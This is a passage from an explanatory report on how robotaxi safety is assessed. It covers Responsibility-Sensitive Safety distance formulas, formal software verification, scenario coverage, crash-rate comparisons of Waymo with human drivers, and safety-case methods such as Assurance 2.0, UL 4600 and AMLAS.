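Tests cover only a sample of possible situations, whereas a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions. The best-known attempt at provable driving rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the same Mobileye paper. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: the car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where its view is limited, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. RSS aims to stop the car from *causing* accidents, but it can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a freeway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it.

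For the first rule, the minimum safe distance behind another car is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the gentlest braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected from the car in front.

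If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. This is close to the two-second gap that driving instructors teach.

The formula needs only the two stopping distances because, in the worst case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. A car at a safe distance can't hit the one ahead without first coming too close. Once it is too close, it has ρ seconds to respond, and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. It avoids a collision in both cases, and the same argument applies if it comes too close again. With several cars nearby, the software calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one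 lane.

But the guarantee is only as good as the numbers that go into it:

| What differs from the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 m |
| The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The sensors report 20 m/s for the car ahead, but it is doing 18 | 45.1 m |
| The robotaxi manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| The car ahead hits something and stops dead | 65.4 m |

In the second row, a robotaxi that kept 40.4 metres away and braked at only 4 m/s² could hit the stopped car at about 23 km/h. It would probably brake harder if it could, but the proof no longer applies. Raising B covers more cases but requires larger gaps, which other drivers will fill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle the values. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof also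 places constraints on everyone else in traffic, which human drivers have not agreed to. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the required response can itself be harsh, which is a problem if the driver behind is following too closely.

Perception is the weakest point. If the software misses the car ahead, it has no value for that car's speed, v_f, to put into the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose independent sensing systems, each of which developers can check with a manageable amount of data. If two systems fail independently, each in one hour out of 30,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which is the paper's accident target. But if 1% of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as fog, joint failures become about 300 times more common.

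RSS also doesn't cover many of the failures described in the previous section. For example, a robotaxi alone in a coned-off lane meets the requirement to keep a safe distance from other cars, even though it shouldn't be there.

### What software proofs now cover

Code can implement a correct formula wrongly. Formal verification guards against this by proving that a program has some property for every permitted input, which used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that pass data to the libraries. They show that each program exits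 normally, without a crash or memory error, on specified inputs of less than 64 MB, assuming a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Eight days later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering a complete program on the more widely used x86 processors.

This could help a robotaxi operator considerably. A car's communications unit unpacks messages, maps and updates from outside, and attackers have long exploited memory errors in this kind of code. A proof can rule out all such errors in the code it covers. Developers would have to repeat the work for their own code and processors, but the falling cost makes this realistic.

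Software can run without crashing and still steer a car into a chain across a driveway. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a proof checker can't verify that the mathematical model matches the real program, or that the specification describes what people want. In tests it cites, AI models' formal descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In another example, an AI tool translated a false step of arithmetic into formal language and in doing so restricted the unknown to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies the step's starting equation, so the false result became provable, because any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption.

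Driving specifications can contain a similar mistake. An engineer could prove that a car never hits a pedestrian, assuming that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. The proof might be flawless, but it would not cover the woman killed in Tempe, who was crossing outside a crosswalk. A proof checker would not detect the error, because it lies in the assumption about how people use roads.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this for perception either. Ullrich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that formal safety proofs could not yet be expected for complex learned systems, and questioned whether a general proof was a sensible goal. Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian, so there is no definition against which to prove the network correct. Proofs are therefore best suited to message handling, braking monitors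 and checks such as the RSS distance.

### Is the scenario list complete enough?

Developers often express coverage as a percentage, which can mean very little. Ten parameters with five values each have nearly 10 million combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods that Patel and colleagues mention, reduces the number of runs by covering smaller groups of values. Covering every pair of values at least once takes only about 40 runs, and the team can then claim 100% pair coverage. But the chain across the car park was dangerous when three values combined: the chain was taut, the light was poor and the car was doing 30 km/h. Forty runs can include at most a third of all three-value combinations. The percentage also leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to include in the parameters, such as a chain.

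Better evidence comes from events that nobody used to build the list, such as new road recordings, police crash reports and other companies' recalls. An assessor can count how many fit none of the scenario types. If all of n independent events fit, no more than about 3/n of such events fall outside the list at 95% confidence, or about one in 1,000 when n is 3,000.

The assessor has to be strict about what counts as a fit. A scenario type called "freeway construction zone" would have matched every one of Waymo's autumn closures, yet the cars still drove into them after the June update. It therefore helps to hide some of the new events from the developers and run the software on them. If it fails 1% of the familiar tests and 8% of the hidden ones, the developers have tuned it to the familiar tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn of this, and it happened in Fail2Drive, where end-to-end models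 did worse on altered routes.

Engineers can also test a set of scenarios by putting old faults back into the software. A good set should catch the fault in Uber's software that discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. If the tests catch only 12 of 20 such faults, the set is inadequate, whatever its coverage percentage. Catching all 20 would be weaker evidence of the set's quality, because the engineers already knew about those faults.

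Even with a very good list of scenarios, a large fleet will regularly meet events that aren't on it. Suppose a car meets one event worth recording every 100 miles, and one in 1,000 of those isn't on the list. A fleet that drives 3 million miles a week would then meet 30 unlisted events a week. The car's response to something it doesn't recognize, which might be to slow down, stop or ask for help, therefore needs as much testing as any scenario on the list. The fairest way to test it is for people outside the development team to choose the objects and situations without telling the developers what they are.

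## Measuring safety from miles driven

On public roads, a car meets situations that nobody planned, and a large fleet meets many of them every week. An assessor can count the fleet's crashes, divide by the miles it drove and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. This works well for minor crashes, but deaths are so rare, even among human drivers, that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to learn much about them.

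### How many miles without a death

If a fleet is involved in deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is e^(−rm). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on r of about 3/m for a fleet that has driven m miles without a death, the same rule that applies to events missing from a scenario list. A fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to a human driver rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

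In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate a car's safety before release, because the test fleets of the time would have needed decades. Driving 275 million miles without a death would only show that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating its death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The human rate also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and 224 million miles without a death would be enough to show that a car probably matches it.

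Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data page. The total was just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 17 million miles a month and must have passed 275 million in July. Apollo Go's total is 390 million kilometres, or about 242 million miles, but it includes distance driven with a safety driver in the car.

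Waymo's record now includes deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo car and died after another vehicle struck him. Waymo's software doesn't seem to have caused either crash, but the death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include both deaths.

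*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and assign the remaining 10% to a rate three times the human one. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability they assign to the higher rate falls to about 2%. If they had started at 50%, it would fall only to 17%. The same miles therefore support different conclusions, depending on how good the earlier evidence was.

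### What Waymo and Swiss Re counted

Injuries are common enough to give useful results much sooner. The main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by a Waymo team and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Its human benchmark comes from state police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (87% to 99%), the largest reduction among eleven crash types.

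Waymo updates these figures on its data page using the same method. Over 271.3 million miles, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the human benchmark. The reductions and benchmarks imply that Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have been in 1,024. For crashes causing serious injury or worse, the counts are 3 and 58. The page shows confidence intervals only in charts, but they are easy to approximate from the counts. Waymo identifies serious-injury crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get a report. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the reduction in these crashes would fall from 95% to 90%.

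Waymo counts crashed vehicles, which is the right unit but easy to confuse with crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make the robotaxis' crash rate look 1.8 times as high, relative to the national rate, as it really is.

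Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark draws on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. According to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), the comparison uses claims as a stand-in for crashes that were the driver's fault. Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles* reports 9 property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, and 2 bodily injury claims where they would have had 26. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the project as an unpaid partnership. Staff of both companies wrote the paper, and Waymo published it.

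Claims have the advantage that an insurer has examined them, but their number doesn't depend only on driving. Waymo's cars film every crash, which probably discourages weak claims and would lower the count even if the cars drove no better than people. Both injury claims were still open.

### An independent recount

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, published its own analysis in July 2026 as a preprint titled *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. They removed duplicates, events off public roads and other unsuitable cases, which left 736 crashes from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, answering yes or maybe for only 22%.

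That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

| Study | Miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Serious injury or worse | 85% | 39–99% |
| Waymo's data page | 271.3 million | Serious injury or worse | 95% | 85–99% |
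| Waymo's data page | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo's data page | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% | 78–95% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% | 72–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

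The intervals for the data page and the claims study are exact Poisson intervals for the counts, treating the human rate as known. All the intervals in the table account only for random variation in the counts, and not for the possibility that the benchmark is wrong. Most of the objections are about that possibility.

### Unreported human crashes

Human drivers often don't report crashes, but a robotaxi company must report even light contact or risk action by NHTSA. A raw comparison therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police, a national estimate that may not fit every city.

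Without this correction, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, but Waymo's reduction is still 74%, compared with 82% with the correction. The airbag comparison uses no correction and also gives 82%. Teoh and colleagues avoid the problem by applying a human reporting standard to Waymo's crashes. The standard is subjective, but they counted every "maybe" as reportable, which raises Waymo's crash rate. Their coding seems reasonable, since police were involved in 68% of the crashes they coded as reportable and 16% of the rest.

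### Which streets, at which hours

The choice of streets matters much more. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues have 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo used San Francisco itself and weighted each small area by how much its cars drive there:

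benchmark = Σ wᵢrᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in area i and rᵢ is the human crash rate there. Suppose people crash 8 times per million miles downtown and twice elsewhere. If they drive a fifth of their miles downtown, their average is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should have a benchmark of 6.2.

The weighting is right in principle, because a robotaxi in dense traffic shouldn't be compared with a commuter in a quiet suburb. But it requires an estimate of human traffic in each small area, and if that estimate is too low for the busiest streets, the benchmark will be too high. An assessor can check how much the result depends on the weighting by using the benchmark less favourable to Waymo. Correcting the 1.27 figure only for unreported crashes gives 1.87, and Waymo's 0.67 is still 64% lower. This check is rough because the years and definitions don't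 match exactly, but it shows a clear advantage for Waymo.

For crashes of all severities, the San Francisco result is weaker. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 35% below that of human drivers, with an interval of roughly 4% to 58%. Waymo had 25 crashes where about 38 would be expected. In Austin, its rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on two crashes.

None of the studies adjusts for time of day. Late-night driving is more dangerous, and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If robotaxis drive more at night than humans, the human benchmark is too low and the robotaxis' advantage is larger than it appears. The figures also don't measure safety in snow, because the cities get hardly any.

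The lack of freeway results is a more urgent problem. Waymo's comparison and the IIHS one both cover only surface streets, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate result. The reductions in the table are therefore not evidence that the freeway driving California stopped in November 2026 was safe.

### Newer cars and better drivers

The average human-driven car is older than a robotaxi and often lacks automatic emergency braking. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* suggests that modern cars would be a fairer comparison. The claims study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than all cars. Newer cars would have had about 64 property damage claims for every 78 from average cars, so the age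 of the car explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

The choice of human driver for the comparison may matter more. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe". Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. If it were half the average, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64%. Comparing robotaxis with these drivers is more relevant to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend. A city estimating how robotaxis affect its injury totals needs the average, since robotaxis replace drivers of every kind.

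Professional drivers would be another useful comparison, but little public data on them exists. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles there. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, which is a good reason not to apply Waymo's results to other companies.

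### Fault and empty cars

Waymo's data page includes all crashes, whoever was to blame, even those in which someone hits a Waymo car waiting at a light. The benchmark for human drivers includes such crashes too, so counting them isn't unfair to Waymo. Ignoring fault also avoids having the company judge its own cars.

The IIHS team judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. Rear-end crashes are also the weakest category on Waymo's page, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. A robotaxi that brakes for a phantom object may be legally blameless when the car behind hits it, which is another reason not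 to judge safety by fault.

Robotaxis often travel empty, which biases their injury figures downward because fewer people are there to get hurt. Of the 64 cars, 31 had nobody inside. But this can't account for most of the reduction, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

Empty trips also add traffic. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than 5.5 miles for each human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes rose. Waymo therefore understates its case for car trips when it replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose. A robotaxi ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk, however, may add crashes from the first mile. Waymo's statement in a September post that at least 841 people avoided injuries has the same problem, because the number is the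 difference between the benchmark and the actual crashes and assumes that a person would otherwise have driven every one of those miles.

### Software that changes during the count

The 271.3 million miles combine results from many versions of Waymo's software and vehicles. The company replies that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the data would leave too little in each part. The first point is correct. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so more than a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026.

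The second point is becoming less true as the fleet grows. A software version that runs for six weeks at the spring 2026 pace covers about 23 million miles, in which the fleet would normally have 16 injury crashes. A version that was 50% worse would have about 24, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 4% of the time if the crash rate hadn't changed. Waymo could therefore publish injury rates by period, and a large deterioration would be visible. This doesn't work for serious injuries, because the fleet would normally have only about 0.25 serious-injury crashes in six weeks, and even a version twice as dangerous would most likely have none.

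### Too few deaths to judge

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The IIHS data can be used to check this. On the same kinds of road, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the usual death rate partly because a crash between two cars is counted once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo had none, but an average human fleet would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

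At the human rate, about 6 fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's page lists three crashes with a serious injury or death, so the number of fatal ones should be two or three, unless police reports are missing. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. This record is encouraging but just short of the usual standard of proof. If the fleet continues to have two fatal crashes for every six expected, it would meet that standard after about another 270 million miles, which would take about 16 months at the spring 2026 pace.

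### Who did the counting

Waymo's employees wrote the main study and maintain the data page, so the company has an interest in the result. But it publishes its crash list, mileage and benchmark data for others to check, and journals have reviewed the method. It also issues release notes that explain changes in the data, such as those that followed NHTSA's revision of its reporting rules in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025).

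The IIHS study is the best independent check, and it reached a similar result with a different method, but it is not entirely separate from Waymo. Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers, and Waymo's page quotes praise from the institute's chief research officer. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan also co-wrote the checklist, and ArenaEV cites her as an outside expert impressed by the data. Joint work on methods is normal in a small field and doesn't make the findings suspect. A more practical weakness is that all these studies use Waymo's own mileage figures. If the company overstated its miles by 10%, its crash rates would look 9% lower than they are. That would hardly affect an 82% reduction, so only a very large mileage error would change the conclusion.

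### Tesla and the Chinese fleets

Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that other companies do not volunteer their driverless miles, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash.

Tesla's robotaxi service, which started in Austin in June 2025, shows how little one can conclude without that information. Electrek counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA up to mid-January 2026, and estimated from a company chart that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 29. Driverless Waymo cars had about 7 per million in the IIHS sample, before the researchers removed crashes too minor to report to police. Tesla's rate looks worse, especially since nearly all its cars then carried an employee who could stop them.

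But the comparison is fragile. The mileage is an estimate, and if the true figure was twice as high, the interval would include Waymo's rate. The IIHS team had also removed events off public roads, which Tesla's count may include. Tesla had redacted its crash descriptions, so an outsider could not tell a scraped bumper from a serious error. Redaction is a wider problem. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions they read were at least partly redacted, and some were blacked out completely. Tesla does publish crash rates for FSD (Supervised), but those rates can't be used for a robotaxi because FSD (Supervised) is driver assistance.

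*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that reports driverless crashes. This can show where a company's cars have unusual trouble, but not how often they crash. A crash type can make up a large share of a company's crashes even when its rate is low. For example, Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers do, but they make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. The share is higher because Waymo's rates for other injury crashes are even further below the human rates.

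Even less public data is available from China. Baidu said in late 2025 that Apollo Go averaged one airbag deployment per 10.1 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo reports 0.29 per million miles when it counts airbags in any vehicle involved and 0.05 when it counts only its own cars. Baidu's figure lies between the two, so whether it is better or worse than Waymo's depends on which vehicles' airbags Baidu counted. The figure may also include cars with safety drivers. Outsiders can't check either point because China has no public crash-by-crash database like NHTSA's.

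### What a crash rate leaves out

A crash rate reflects the conditions the fleet has driven in, which so far include almost no attacks. A fleet with an easily hijacked update server would have the same crash rate as one with a secure server until somebody tried to break in, and attempts could become common within weeks of someone publishing an exploit. Only testing by people acting as attackers can measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

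Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. None of Waymo's 24 closed-lane events in 2026 would have raised its crash rate, even if the comparison had covered freeways.

Rare failures that affect every car at once are the hardest to detect this way. The confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently, which is reasonable for human drivers but not for cars that all get the same update at about the same time. Suppose a faulty update or a hacked server would cause 100 serious crashes in one day, once every ten years on average. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year and otherwise has two serious crashes a year would then average 12 a year, six times the number in a year without such a failure. Human drivers would have about 43 over the same distance, so the fleet would still be safer. But its true reduction in serious crashes would be 72%, well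 below the interval of 85% to 99% calculated from Waymo's serious crashes, and any two years of data would have an 82% chance of including no such failure.

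## Building and judging the safety case

A new robotaxi has no crash record, and even a long record provides little evidence about attacks or a faulty update that reaches every car at once. To release a robotaxi, a developer has to combine test results, design analyses and any road data into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

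### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops at red lights". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes trustworthy facts. The argument explains why those facts make the claim true. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers' public safety reports often only imply an argument.

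The top claim is usually that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by what society considers morally unacceptable, so engineers can't settle that claim by measurement alone. They divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check against evidence. Many teams draw the claims as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation.

Loba and colleagues, who include staff of the truck maker MAN and the inspection company TÜV SÜD, recommend making separate arguments about the vehicle and the organisation that builds it. They also separate the argument that risk is low from the argument for trusting that conclusion. A braking test belongs to the argument about risk, while an explanation of why the test track resembles a city street belongs to the argument about trust. If a developer mixes the two, a reader can easily miss that nobody has explained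 why the track is a suitable substitute for the street.

### One branch: yielding to pedestrians at night

The safety case for a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h might include the claim "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at night". If the robotaxi responds in one second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it must detect a pedestrian at least that far away. The table gives an invented example of the branch of the safety case that supports this claim.

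| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the ways people cross at night | Hazard analysis, police crash reports | Nobody listed a person lying in the road |
| Perception detects pedestrians by 30 metres | 3,000 recorded night encounters, none detected late | Most recordings come from well-lit streets |
| Prediction expects them to enter the car's path | Replays of recorded crossings | People in a recording can't react to the car |
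| The planner brakes in time | Simulation, track tests with a dummy | The track was dry |
| The car copes when a sensor fails | Tests with one sensor switched off | Mud can block a camera and a LiDAR together |
| An attacker can't hide the pedestrian or alter the software | Threat analysis, attempted break-ins | Someone publishes a better attack |
| All of this holds for the software now on the road | Version records, repeated tests | An update went out after the tests |

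An assessor could start with the 3,000 encounters, which look like the strongest evidence but don't rule out a dangerous fleet. With no late detections among them, the true rate of late detections could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 cars that each yield to five pedestrians a night would average five late detections a night. A car that detects a stationary pedestrian at 20 metres instead of 30 will hit that person at about 39 km/h.

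The developer could collect more encounters, but would need 3 million without a late detection to bring the bound down to one in a million. Adding a second detection system helps if the two rarely fail together. Limiting the car to 30 km/h on dark streets would be quicker, because at that speed it can stop within 14 metres, so a detection at 20 metres is early enough.

The assessor would then ask how the team knew that there were 3,000 pedestrians. If the count came from the car's own sensors, it leaves out anyone whom all the sensors missed. People watching video from a separate thermal camera could count the pedestrians independently. The assessor should also ask how many streets and nights the recordings cover.

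Small doubts also add up, and a reviewer who approves each row in turn might miss this. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the seven sub-claims and the argument needs all of them, confidence in the whole argument is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, when the doubts are independent. Depending on how the doubts overlap, it could be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

People who expect a system to be safe are bad at this kind of attack. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

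### Assurance 2.0: writing the doubts down

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, records doubts in the safety case itself. The developer must answer each doubt, called a defeater, or openly accept it as a remaining risk (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

The method also allows only five kinds of argument step. In the pedestrian branch, *concretion* turns "yields at night" into "detects by 30 metres and stops", and *decomposition* splits that into the rows of the table. *Evidence incorporation* attaches the recordings, and *calculation* turns 3,000 clean encounters into a bound of 0.1%. *Substitution* replaces a claim about city streets with one about the test track. This step is the most likely to be wrong, so it needs a side claim that the track and the streets are similar enough.

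The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the verdict. This is a very high standard for a car on public streets. Three Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes three days after an update meant to reduce such entries, and it is hard to see how anyone could have ruled that out in advance.

Chen and colleagues find that Assurance 2.0 still lacks a good way to measure confidence, a standard breakdown that would catch missing claims, and enough automation for software that changes often. They propose a grid for end-to-end driving. It divides the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and lists what to check in each phase under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. One of them works at Wayve, which develops end-to-end driving. The grid would remind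 a team to check who labelled the night images and how well, but the team could still miss specific hazards, such as people lying in the road.

### What the standards add

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, contains criteria for deciding whether a safety case is acceptable. Developers have to address a very wide range of topics or explain why they don't apply. According to Loba and colleagues, the standard doesn't provide a process or requirements for constructing the argument. It also sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could conform while accepting quite different risks.

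ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles. Developers who follow it identify hazards specific to the AI, check the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitor the system in use. For the pedestrian branch, the team would have to specify how the data should represent dark clothing and unlit streets, then show that it does. The team must still decide how many images are enough. Chen and colleagues add that developers of end-to-end systems can't rely only on standards, because few validated ones exist for such new technology.

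AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the safety argument for a machine-learning component in more detail. It has six stages, from defining the component's role to putting it into the vehicle, with a template argument for each. The developer turns "stop for pedestrians" into a requirement that can be tested, such as a limit on how many frames in a row the network may miss a person. The developer then argues that the data suits this requirement, that training was sound, and that the network passes tests on data its builders did not use. Chen and colleagues point out that the evidence is expensive to produce, most of the work is manual, and AMLAS does not fully cover systems that keep learning after release.

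Security has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and its own document, the cybersecurity case. If two teams write the safety case and the cybersecurity case separately, they can leave a gap. For example, the safety team might assume that the car runs the software they tested, and the security team might show that the signing keys are well protected, but nobody checks whether an attacker with a stolen supplier account could get altered software signed. A joint argument places each security claim under the safety claim that depends on it.

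Safety and security evidence are hard to combine. A "Low" feasibility rating from a threat analysis is not a probability, so an assessor can't multiply it by a detection failure rate. It is often better to argue about consequences, for instance that no forged message from remote assistance can make the car exceed walking pace in a closed lane. A braking test stays valid while the car and its surroundings stay the same, but a newly published attack can undermine a successful defence test even if neither has changed. The joint case should therefore state which events require each security claim to be reassessed. It should also settle in advance how much retesting an urgent security patch needs, since the security team will want to release it within hours and the safety team may want weeks to test it.

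### Why learned components resist this treatment

Engineers can divide a braking system into a pump, lines, valves and pads, specify each part, and argue that the parts together stop the car. They can't make the same argument for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because no layer has a defined function such as detecting legs, and the network as a whole has no complete specification. The safety argument for the network therefore has to rest on how it behaves on data.

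A team can instead divide the data by condition. Five levels of lighting, four kinds of clothing, five postures and four distances make 400 combinations, so 3,000 encounters spread evenly would give seven or eight for each. Eight encounters without a failure for a crouching person in dark clothes on an unlit street would still allow a failure rate of 31%. Real encounters won't be spread evenly, and the most dangerous combinations may have none.

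Retraining the network weakens the team's earlier safety evidence, because the old tests were of a different network. The team can easily replay the old recordings through the new network. But if it has added the hard cases from those recordings to the training data, a good score no longer shows how the network handles people it hasn't encountered. Lee and colleagues warn that when a product is built on another company's AI model, the supplier may change the model without notice, so the system in use is no longer the one in the safety case.

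In their survey of AI safety assurance, Ullrich and colleagues conclude that current methods can't deal with these problems and that safety assurance must become based on data. Developers would treat the training data as a set of assumptions, test them, and keep checking them throughout the vehicle's life. Ullrich and colleagues also find that car-industry standards lag behind general AI standards in recognising how much depends on data. The survey appeared in November 2024, around the same time as ISO/PAS 8800, which closes part of that gap. Their criticism of current methods is convincing, but their proposal is still quite vague, and they leave its exact definition to future research.

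### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and written or spoken instructions into driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one of them, SimLingo, the camera-only model that did well in the CARLA simulator.

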